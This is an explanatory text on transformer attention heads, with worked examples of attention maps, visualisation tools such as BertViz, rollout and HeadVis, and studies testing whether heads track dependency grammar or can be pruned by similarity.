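# Reading Attention Maps for Grammar and Using Head Similarity to Set the Number of Heads

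## Attention heads, attention maps and the two questions asked of them

An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A head moves information between the words of a text. For each text, it produces a table of numbers, called an attention map, showing how strongly each word draws on each other word. Maps are easy to extract and draw, and some look much like grammatical structure. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) remarked that many heads seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. Since then, people have read the maps as evidence that a model has learned grammatical relations, and some have compared heads with one another to decide how many a model needs.

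### From tokens to a map

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the token's vector, so every token carries a running sum of its original vector and every layer's contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

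Attention by itself does not account for word order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The original transformer therefore added a pattern of sines and cosines, different for each position, to the token vectors. Vaswani and colleagues chose that pattern because they expected it to make attending at a fixed distance easy to learn. A model can thus easily learn a head that always attends one word to the left, and in English that word is often grammatically related to the current one.

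Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Multiplying a token's vector $x_i$ by them gives the token's query $q_i$, key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. The query represents the token as the one collecting information, the key represents it as a candidate for other tokens to draw on, and the value is what those other tokens receive if they do. To find out how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key (multiply matching entries, then add) and converts the scores into shares:

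$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $l$ runs over all the tokens that token $i$ can attend to. The softmax makes every weight positive by taking exponentials, and makes each token's weights add up to 1 by dividing by their sum. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

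The head then averages the values using these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the average back to the model's width:

$$o_i=\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

The attention map is the full table of $\alpha_{ij}$, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to.

As an example, we compute the row for *cats* in the sentence *dogs chase cats*, with one token per word. Suppose the query for *cats* is (1, 1, 0, 2), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for *dogs*, (0, 2, 0, 1) for *chase* and (0, 0, 1, 0) for *cats*. Queries and keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$.

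| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| chase | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| cats | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.335, 0.755). If the model's width is four and the rows of $W_O$ are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 0), the head's output is (0.335, 1.510, 0, 0.335), which the layer adds to the residual stream of *cats*. The same steps for *dogs* and *chase* fill the other two rows of the map.

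All the heads in a layer do this at the same time, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues described the last step as joining the heads' averages end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as splitting the large matrix into one block per head, running each head separately and adding the outputs to the residual stream. A single head can therefore be removed by dropping its term from the sum, although later layers use that sum and may behave differently.

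They also point out that where a head attends is separate from what it moves. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what it moves. An attention map shows only the result of the QK circuit. Changing the value of *chase* in the example to (0, 0) leaves the map the same, with two thirds of the weight on *chase*, but the average becomes (0.335, 0.090) and *chase* contributes nothing to it.

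### Models that see the whole text and models that see only the past

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, lets every token attend to the text on both sides of it. In the GPT models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) note in *BERT* that the literature often calls the two-sided kind a transformer encoder, and calls the left-only kind a decoder because it can generate text.

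The difference follows from the training task. BERT's training selects 15 percent of the tokens, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. A GPT model learns to predict the next token, which it could simply copy if it could look ahead. The decoder therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. As a result, the half of a decoder's map above the diagonal is always zero, and the first token always gives itself a weight of 1. In *dogs chase cats*, the mask would leave the row for *cats* unchanged because *cats* is the last token, but it would set the entry for *cats* in the row for *chase* to zero.

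*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studies the attention maps of BERT's base version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144 maps for every text. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads and produces 9,216. BERT is also an encoder, while current chat models are decoders, so findings about BERT's maps need fresh testing before anyone applies them to a chat model.

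### Head count and head size

A head count means little without the head size, which is the number of entries in each of a head's query, key and value vectors. Head size is usually the model's width divided by the number of heads. The original transformer had a width of 512 and 8 heads of size 64, BERT-base has a width of 768 and 12 heads of size 64, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and 96 heads of size 128.

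Under this convention, the number of heads does not affect the number of parameters. With width $d$ and $h$ heads of size $s$, each of the four matrices in an attention layer has $d \times h \times s$ parameters, for a total of $4dhs$. If $s = d/h$, the total is $4d^2$, which does not depend on $h$. At BERT-base's width, the four matrices have about 2.36 million parameters per layer, whether the layer has 6, 12 or 24 heads.

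The other convention keeps the head size fixed, so the number of parameters grows with the number of heads. *TransMLA* (2025), a paper on compressing attention, writes the matrices with head count and head size as separate quantities. At width 768 and head size 64, each head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 parameters, so going from 12 heads to 16 raises the layer's total from 2.36 million to 3.15 million.

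When a model's total size is fixed, adding heads makes each head smaller, so an effect of head size can be mistaken for an effect of head count. Vaswani and colleagues trained translation models with different numbers of heads, all with 65 million parameters, and scored them with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A single head of size 512 scored 24.9, 8 heads and 16 heads both scored 25.8, and 32 heads of size 16 scored 25.4. When they kept 8 heads and shrank only the queries and keys to 16 entries, the score also fell, to 25.1, and the model shrank to 58 million parameters. The 32-head model may therefore have scored lower because its heads were too small, rather than because it had too many.

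Removing a head from a trained model removes that head's parameters and leaves the other heads the same size, so the parameter count changes as it does when head size is fixed.

Many recent models have more query heads than sets of keys and values, which further complicates counting heads. In grouped-query attention, as defined in *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023), the query heads are divided into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. This is ordinary multi-head attention if each group has one query head, and multi-query attention if all the query heads are in a single group. The aim is to generate text faster, because the decoder has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and fewer sets mean less to load. According to *HydraHead* (2026), modern large language models predominantly use the grouped design. Each query head still has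 its own queries, and therefore its own map, but removing one saves less than it would in BERT because the rest of its group still needs the shared keys and values.

### Dependency relations

To say that a map looks grammatical, one needs an independent description of the grammar. Most studies of attention heads take theirs from dependency parsing, which describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between pairs of words. In each link one word depends on another, and that other word is its governor. (Linguists usually call the governor the "head", an unfortunate clash with attention heads.) Every word has exactly one governor except the root of the sentence, which has none. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give this example:

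| Word | Governor | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|
| United | canceled | subject |
| canceled | none | root |
| the | flights | determiner |
| morning | flights | compound |
| flights | canceled | direct object |
| to | Houston | case marker |
| Houston | flights | nominal modifier |

The standard measure of a parser is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which it finds the correct governor, regardless of how it labels the link. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a parser given *Book me the flight through Houston* attaches five of the six words correctly but mislabels one of those five links. Its UAS is 5/6, or 83 percent, but its score is 4/6 when labels also count.

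A UAS can look respectable even when the method uses no grammar. For the sentence in the table, the rule "the governor is always the next word" is right about *United*, *morning* and *to*, three words out of seven, which gives a UAS of 43 percent.

The table also shows why direction matters in a decoder. Four of the six words with a governor (*United*, *the*, *morning* and *to*) come before it. In a GPT-style map, these four cannot attend to their governors, so the link can appear only in the governor's row, as attention back to the dependent. Checking only whether words attend to their governors would miss most of the grammar that such a model could be tracking.

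### The two questions

Does a map that looks grammatical show a learned grammatical relation, or a spurious correlation? A spurious correlation is a pattern that coincides with the relation of interest in the data without being that relation, and it fails where the two differ. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that match particular relations with high accuracy, such as the link between a verb and its direct object. But the weight of 0.665 from *cats* to *chase* could come from a head that attends to an object's governor, the previous word, or the nearest verb. In *dogs chase small cats*, the governor of *cats* is still *chase*, but the previous word is *small*, so this sentence distinguishes the governor rule from the positional one. The nearest verb is still *chase*, so testing the nearest-verb rule requires a different sentence.

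Even if a pattern passes every such test, the model may not use it. The values behind the large weights may be close to zero, as with the altered value of *chase*, or later layers may not use what the head writes. Clark and colleagues found that a large part of BERT's attention goes to the marker that separates passages of text, and that changing this attention hardly affects the model's predictions. A reading of a map can therefore be wrong in two independent ways, because the pattern may track something other than grammar or the model may not use the pattern. For example, the model may depend on a head that only copies from the previous word, yet make no use of one that tracks direct objects perfectly. Better test sentences and comparisons with simple rival rules can reveal that a pattern does not track grammar. Testing whether the model uses the pattern requires intervening in the model,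 for instance by switching the head off and measuring how much performance drops.

The other question is whether similar heads can be removed and whether dissimilar heads mean that a model needs more. The idea is reasonable enough, since if two heads do the same work, one is unnecessary, and if all the heads do different work, the model may have too few. Pruning experiments have also shown that many heads can be removed with little loss, though others are critical. But a head can be expendable either because another head duplicates it or because it does very little, and a similarity measure can detect only duplication.

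Comparing only attention maps can also mislead, because two heads with identical maps can have different OV circuits and copy entirely different information from the same words. Deleting one of them may therefore do real damage. Dissimilarity is even weaker evidence about how many heads a model needs. Two randomly initialized, untrained heads have dissimilar matrices and do nothing useful, so a model whose heads all differ doesn't necessarily need more of them. If the heads divide a fixed width between them, each additional head also makes the others smaller.

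## Ways of drawing attention, from one sentence to a whole corpus

Each head produces a new attention map for every sentence, so a corpus yields more maps than anyone can read. Every display therefore has to select or summarise them, and what it leaves out limits what readers can conclude. The simplest displays show one head on one sentence. Others combine all the layers, average over thousands of sentences, or gather the passages in which a head attends most strongly.

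### Getting the maps

Current models usually do not keep their attention maps. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, explains that basic attention writes the full table of weights to memory, which slows the model down. For a text of 16,000 tokens, each head's map has 256 million entries. FlashAttention, a faster method, produces the same output without storing the map. It goes through the keys in blocks, keeps a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the block's scores. The final value of each weight depends on the sum over all the keys, which is complete only after the last block, when the earlier scores are already gone.

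Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) report in *OrigaMI* that methods of this kind are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models at scale, so anyone who wants the maps has to compute them again. Doing so reduced throughput by 19.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with inputs of 16,000 tokens. Blum and colleagues also modified FlashAttention to save the weights above a chosen threshold as it runs, which reduced throughput by 5.2 percent. Because each token's weights add up to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 weights per token to store.

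The extra computation hardly matters for a handful of short sentences, and Hugging Face's library lets users switch a model to the basic method, called "eager". The resulting maps are worth checking, because nonzero entries above the diagonal in a decoder's map mean the extraction has gone wrong.

### One sentence at a time

A heat map colours each cell of one head's map for one text by its weight, with the attending tokens down the side and the tokens they attend to along the top. A bright diagonal means that tokens attend to themselves, a line just below the diagonal means that each token attends to the one before it, and a vertical stripe means that many tokens attend to the same token.

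In most attention maps a few tokens receive most of the weight, so a linear colour scale leaves everything else dark. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches of attention maps, and its reconstructions were corrupted until they put the weights on a logarithmic scale. This scale preserves the order of the weights and makes faint structure visible, but it also makes very small weights look substantial.

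The same numbers can also be drawn as lines. BertViz, described in Vig's (2019) *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines show larger weights, and each head has its own colour. Users can select a single token or, in BERT, show only the lines that run from one sentence to another. In GPT-2 small, Vig found heads that linked items in a list, picked out verbs, or connected acronyms to the phrases they abbreviate. Overlaying several heads makes the lines hard to follow, though, and thin lines are easy to overlook.

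Vig used one such picture to suggest a possible source of gender bias in GPT-2. He gave the model the sentence *The doctor asked the nurse a question*, followed by either *She* or *He*. The model's continuations implied that *She* was the nurse and *He* the doctor. In one head, *She* attended strongly to *nurse*, while *He* attended more to *doctor*. This is a good lead, but it rests on one pair of sentences, and the picture doesn't show whether the continuations depended on that head. Testing that would require switching the head off (ablation).

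BertViz's model view helps readers compare heads on a single text by drawing every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head position. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its grid has 384 thumbnails. The words are too small to read, but the coarse shapes are still visible. For example, heads that connect two sentences appear as a cross-hatch, and Vig proposed looking for these when studying how BERT detects paraphrases. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) used GPT-2 and saw several heads in the first layer whose tokens attended to themselves, others whose tokens nearly all attended to the first token, and, deeper in the model, heads with only a few sharp lines.

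BertViz's neuron view shows how the weights for a single attending token are calculated. Its columns show the token's query, the keys, their entry-by-entry products, the sums of those products and the weights after the softmax. (Vig calls each entry of a query or key a neuron.) In *dogs chase cats*, the query for *cats* was (1, 1, 0, 2) and the key for *chase* was (0, 2, 0, 1). The products are (0, 2, 0, 2), so the second and fourth entries contribute equally to the score of 4.

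The neuron view can help explain a pattern as well as display it. In one GPT-2 head, attention fades steadily with distance. The view showed that the head's queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so attention hardly depended on the words themselves, and that a few entries accounted for most of the fading. Vig suggested, but did not test, that editing those entries could lengthen or shorten the head's reach.

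None of these displays includes the values, so none of them can show what a head moves.

### Combining the layers with attention rollout

Maps from higher layers are also harder to interpret. In those layers, the vector at the position of *chase* contains information from other words too, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily mean a strong link to the word *chase*. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. It combines all the maps for one text into a single table showing how much each final position draws on each input token.

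The method has three steps. It first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer into one map $W$. It then averages $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Finally, the method multiplies these matrices across the layers, with later layers on the left.

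Take an encoder with two layers and a text of two tokens, whose averaged maps are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the rollout is

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.36&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

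The second layer's map gives a weight of 0.2 from the second token to the first, but the rollout gives 0.36. Of this, 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) comes through the second token's own position, which had already taken in 0.3 of the first token in layer one. The other 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) comes from attending to the first position in layer two.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each final position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, 0.1 flows from the second position to the first token through one path and 0.3 through the other, for a total of 0.4.

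They tested both methods on a small encoder with six layers of eight heads, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To estimate how much each word mattered, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They also estimated this from gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each word's vector. The table gives the average rank correlation between these estimates and attention from the token that the classifier reads. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the words in the same order.

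| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, first layer, word replacement | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Verb model, last layer, word replacement | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, last layer, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on sentiment, last layer, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout greatly improves on raw attention in the last layer of the small model. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout in the last, and on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, all three methods are close to useless. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, also objected that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that measures relevance independently of the model and compared their methods only with raw attention.

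Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, the rescaling of vectors between steps and the feedforward networks, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Because rollout averages the heads, it also loses the differences between them. The second row of $W_1$, (0.6, 0.4), could be the average of two identical heads, or of one head with (1, 0) and another with (0.2, 0.8). Rollout also assumes an equal split between a token's own vector and its attention output, but in a real model either one can be much larger than the other.

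Rollout can also lose information as layers are added. In the example, the two rows of $A_1$ differ by 0.6 in each column, but the rows of the rollout differ by only 0.39. Biccari and colleagues found that rows became more alike with depth in transformers that predict people's ages from metabolic measurements. When the rows are nearly the same, the rollout can still rank the input tokens, but it no longer shows which token draws on which, and finding grammatical links requires that information. They note that multiplying such matrices can produce this convergence by itself, so the convergence is not evidence of learning. They use rollout only as a diagnostic of how attention spreads.

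In a decoder, rollout also shifts weight towards the start of the text. Suppose the second of two tokens divides its attention equally between itself and the first at every layer. After the averaging, it keeps 0.75 of its own share at each layer, which leaves 0.75¹², or about 3 percent, after 12 layers. Rollout would then attribute 97 percent of the second token's final vector to the first token, even though the two tokens received equal attention at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a decoder.

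### Averages over a corpus

A pattern that is striking in one sentence may be absent from the next thousand. To find out what heads do in general, Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia, used an automatic parser to label them, and computed weighted averages of the form

$$\frac{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,f(i,j)}{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the sentences. If $f$ is 1 when token $j$ is a noun and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of the head's attention that goes to nouns. If $f$ is 1 when a dependency relation links the two tokens, the result is what they call dependency alignment. And if $f$ is the distance $i-j$, the result is the average distance over which the head attends. The row for *cats* in *dogs chase cats* had weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so 0.335 of its attention goes to nouns, 0.665 follows a dependency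 relation and the mean distance is 1.155.

Before averaging, they removed all attention to the first token of each sentence. That token received 57 percent of the attention on average, and more than 97 percent in some heads, apparently because heads default to it when no other token is relevant. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. Removing it makes the remaining attention easier to see, but the averages then describe less than half of GPT-2's attention. It can also change the results considerably. For example, excluding attention to *dogs* raises the share of attention from *cats* that follows a dependency relation from 0.665 to 0.88.

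Many heads favoured certain parts of speech. One head in the tenth layer gave 43 percent of its attention to nouns, against a mean of 21 percent over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave at least double the mean share. The five heads that most favoured determiners, such as *the*, were all in the first four layers, and the five that most favoured proper nouns were all in the last three. Attention spanned the longest distances in the deepest layers and followed dependency relations most closely in the middle ones.

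High dependency alignment in the middle layers does not by itself show that GPT-2 handles grammar there. Layer 4, head 11 (counting from zero) had the highest alignment of any head, 0.42, but it attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's weights vary between sentences for the same pair of positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this head had the lowest score, 0.004. In their corpus, neighbouring tokens have a 42 percent chance of being in a dependency relation, so a rule that always picks the previous token would achieve the same alignment.

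The problem affects more than one head. The chance that two tokens have a dependency relation falls from 0.42 for neighbours to 0.07 at a distance of five tokens and 0.02 at ten. Across all heads, average attention distance and dependency alignment correlated at −0.73, and layers 2 to 4, where attention spans the shortest distances, also had the highest alignment. Much of the apparent grammar could therefore come from attending to nearby words.

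Averages also hide what a head does in particular sentences, so Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences for each head by their largest single attention weight and read the top ones. One head in the last layer attended from commas to the place name before them, as in *Amman, Jordan*, which would help the model predict the country. Another attended from the end of a noun phrase back to its main noun, which helps to predict the verb. Most heads responded to several kinds of pattern. Because this ranking selects extreme cases, a head that gives a place name a very large weight in a few sentences may attend mostly to something else.

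### Plotting queries and keys together

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that shows individual tokens from many sentences without averaging them. For each head, it takes about 200 sentences and represents every token by two vectors, a query and a key, which each have 64 entries in BERT-base and GPT-2 small. It then projects these vectors into two or three dimensions and plots them. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys it attends to.

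Two adjustments make the distance between a query and a key a better guide to attention without changing the attention weights. The first adds the same vector $a$ to every key, so that the queries and keys have the same centre. Each score $q_i\cdot k_j$ becomes $q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot a$, and the softmax cancels the added term because it is the same for every key. The second multiplies all the queries by some number $c$ and divides all the keys by it, which leaves every query-key product unchanged. With these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and the query-key product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher scores.

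The resulting plots have recognisable shapes. Several heads in BERT's layer 3 produce spirals, and colouring the points by position showed that tokens in one of these heads attend to the next token. Plots made of many small clumps also came from heads that attend by position. Where queries and keys with related meanings cluster together, tokens tend to attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word. Someone looking for grammar could use these shapes to set aside the positional heads before parsing.

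One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked how far to trust these plots, since two of the three projection methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are known to distort distances. Like BertViz, the plots also omit the value vectors. Three interviewees thought that comparing heads could help with pruning or editing models, but the missing value vectors matter a great deal for those tasks.

### HeadVis: one head across many texts

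*HeadVis*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, also shows what information the heads move. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool to study heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and released the interface as open source, with a demonstration on Google's small Gemma 3 model.

The user starts from a scatter plot with one point per head. The axes and colours can show the head's layer or one of several measurements of its behaviour. The idea is that heads with extreme values often do something interpretable. Selecting a head shows the passages of ordinary text where its attention weights are largest, and hovering over a token shows where that token attends.

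A third view uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis collects the token pairs for which the head's output is largest and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately. If the points form clusters, the head may have several functions. Luger and colleagues treat these plots only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

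The most detailed view breaks an attention score down into features. A feature here is a direction in the model's vectors that becomes active for something recognisable, such as the current token being a line break. If token $i$'s vector is roughly a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$, its score for token $j$ is roughly

$$q_i\cdot k_j\approx\sum_a\sum_b f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;(d_aW_Q)\cdot(d_bW_K)$$

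Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Sorting the terms by size, which HeadVis calls QK attribution, suggests why the head attends where it does. OV attribution does the same for the head's output, pairing features of the attended token with features the head writes.

Luger and colleagues first applied these views to induction heads. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B, which helps the model predict that B will come next. A simple score, the average attention weight on token pairs that fit this pattern exactly, locates such heads in the scatter plot. The score misses the looser variants they found in the middle layers, in which the two As need to match only in some respect. In one of these heads, the word *gleam* at the end of a line of verse attended to the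 line break after *dream*, although *gleam* had not occurred before.

QK attribution explained the match by showing that the strongest pair of features linked a line ending in an "ea" sound to a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution showed that the head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so only its choice of where to attend was loose. Other heads of this type matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, and kinship terms such as *aunt* and *uncle*.

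### Heads with several functions

Earlier work on how the model breaks lines had found that the second head helps compute the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also does two unrelated things. The model splits long words into pieces, and the head attends from *ability* back to *interpret* in *interpretability*. The model also splits years, such as 1776 into *1* and *776*, and the head attends from *776* to *1*. These three behaviours account for most of the head's strongest examples, and they form separate clusters in the PCA plots of its queries, keys and outputs.

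When Luger and colleagues ran each year through the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the example passages and feature pairs had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. They are fairly certain that the head has three functions. A stricter test would split it into three heads, one for each function, and check that together they reproduce the original.

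Heads with varied behaviour seem to be common. Katzy and colleagues studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, using their vision model to sort about 110,000 maps for each head into clusters of similar shape. In the smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, most heads produced only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7-billion version produced a wide variety, particularly in later layers, and the 15-billion version had fewer such heads than the 7-billion one. Few clear shapes appeared when the input was random tokens, so most of the shapes depend on meaningful text. The number of clusters is only a rough guide to the number of functions, because the method put similar square patterns of different sizes into different clusters. Katzy and colleagues also say that it identifies patterns without explaining them.

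A head that performs a single function can also appear to do several different things. Earlier work had described the third head in Luger and colleagues' study as an answer-selection head, because in multiple-choice questions it attends to the correct answer and copies that answer's label. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, and in the PCA plots the points formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues examined examples that included a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In these examples, at positions where the model was about to repeat content it had marked as relevant, the head attended to that content and copied it.

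Each of these examples involved different features, so the head might still perform many separate functions that happen to look similar. To test this, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for a correct answer through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that then pointed in nearly the same direction. The features they found also marked relevant content of various kinds, although they were almost unrelated to one another in the residual stream. When they ran the same test on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, they found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest.

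The narrow task was misleading in both cases. Line breaking revealed only one of the line-width head's three functions, and multiple choice revealed only a special case of what the answer-selection head does. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Scoring heads on a single dependency relation is also a narrow task. A head that links verbs to their objects in parsed sentences may mostly do something quite different in other text, so calling it "the direct-object head" would claim more than the score supports.

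### Information that an earlier head put there

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams, in a pattern that at first puzzled Luger and colleagues. In one passage it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from *Knicks* but not from *Nets*, the team for which he is best known. In test sentences they wrote, *Madrid* attended more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. The head seemed to attend to whatever does not belong, which they named same-set suppression.

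To test it, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). After the head's matrices turn the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for its own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones. A negative similarity lowers the attention score, so the country attends less to its own cities.

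On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and in others every place came from the same region. In one example, *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast* gave a weight of 0.87 to the word *a* in *we've had a real laugh*, which looked like noise. In the QK attribution, the strongest contribution came from a feature for Ivory Coast on the query side and a feature for Zambia on the key side. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it.

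When Luger and colleagues replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With *Lusaka*, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Most replacements lowered the weight, so the fall alone would prove little. But both weights were also well below 0.27, the median across the other 51 African countries they tried, as same-set suppression predicts.

Luger and colleagues still had to explain how a feature for Zambia became active at the word *a*. The passage had earlier mentioned *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so they searched for heads that attended from *a* to that name. They found one in an earlier layer that wrote the same Zambian features to the position of *a*, where the later head read them. Researchers call this K-composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

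The mixing of information between positions complicates reading attention maps for grammar. A large weight on *chase* in *dogs chase cats* may be due to information that an earlier head copied there from *dogs*. Rollout accounts for this mixing only as proportions, and it cannot distinguish a feature that attracts attention from one that has no effect. Conversely, a weight between two words with no grammatical link may look like a mistake but still carry information that the model uses.

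HeadVis also has limitations. Luger and colleagues have so far used it to study one pair of tokens at a time, but the softmax makes all the tokens compete for attention. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and studying a single pair would not reveal this. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads and make sense only when those heads are viewed together, although they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. If a model handled a grammatical relation this way, the relation might not appear in any single head's map.

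## Testing heads against grammatical annotation

A head that tracks a grammatical relation should do so across thousands of sentences, and more accurately than a rule that always picks the word a fixed number of positions to the left or right. Clark and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2019, and most later work on heads and grammar uses some version of it. The test treats each head as a crude parser. For any given word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most attention from it.

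### The most-attended-word test

The test needs a corpus with a dependency parse for every sentence. Clark and colleagues used newspaper articles from the Penn Treebank, a standard parsed corpus of English. A parse links whole words, but BERT splits about 8 percent of the words in that corpus into pieces, so they first turned each map of tokens into a map of words. They summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so the weights from each word still sum to 1.

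Suppose a model splits *kittens* in *dogs chase kittens* into *kit* and *tens*, and one head produces this map:

| From | dogs | chase | kit | tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| chase | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| kit | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| tens | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Merging the pieces gives:

| From | dogs | chase | kittens |
|---|---|---|---|
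| dogs | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| chase | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| kittens | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The next step finds the other word that gets the most attention in each row, ignoring BERT's special markers. Here *dogs* and *chase* both point to *kittens*, and *kittens* points to *chase*. Merging changes the result for *dogs*, whose largest single weight before merging went to *chase*.

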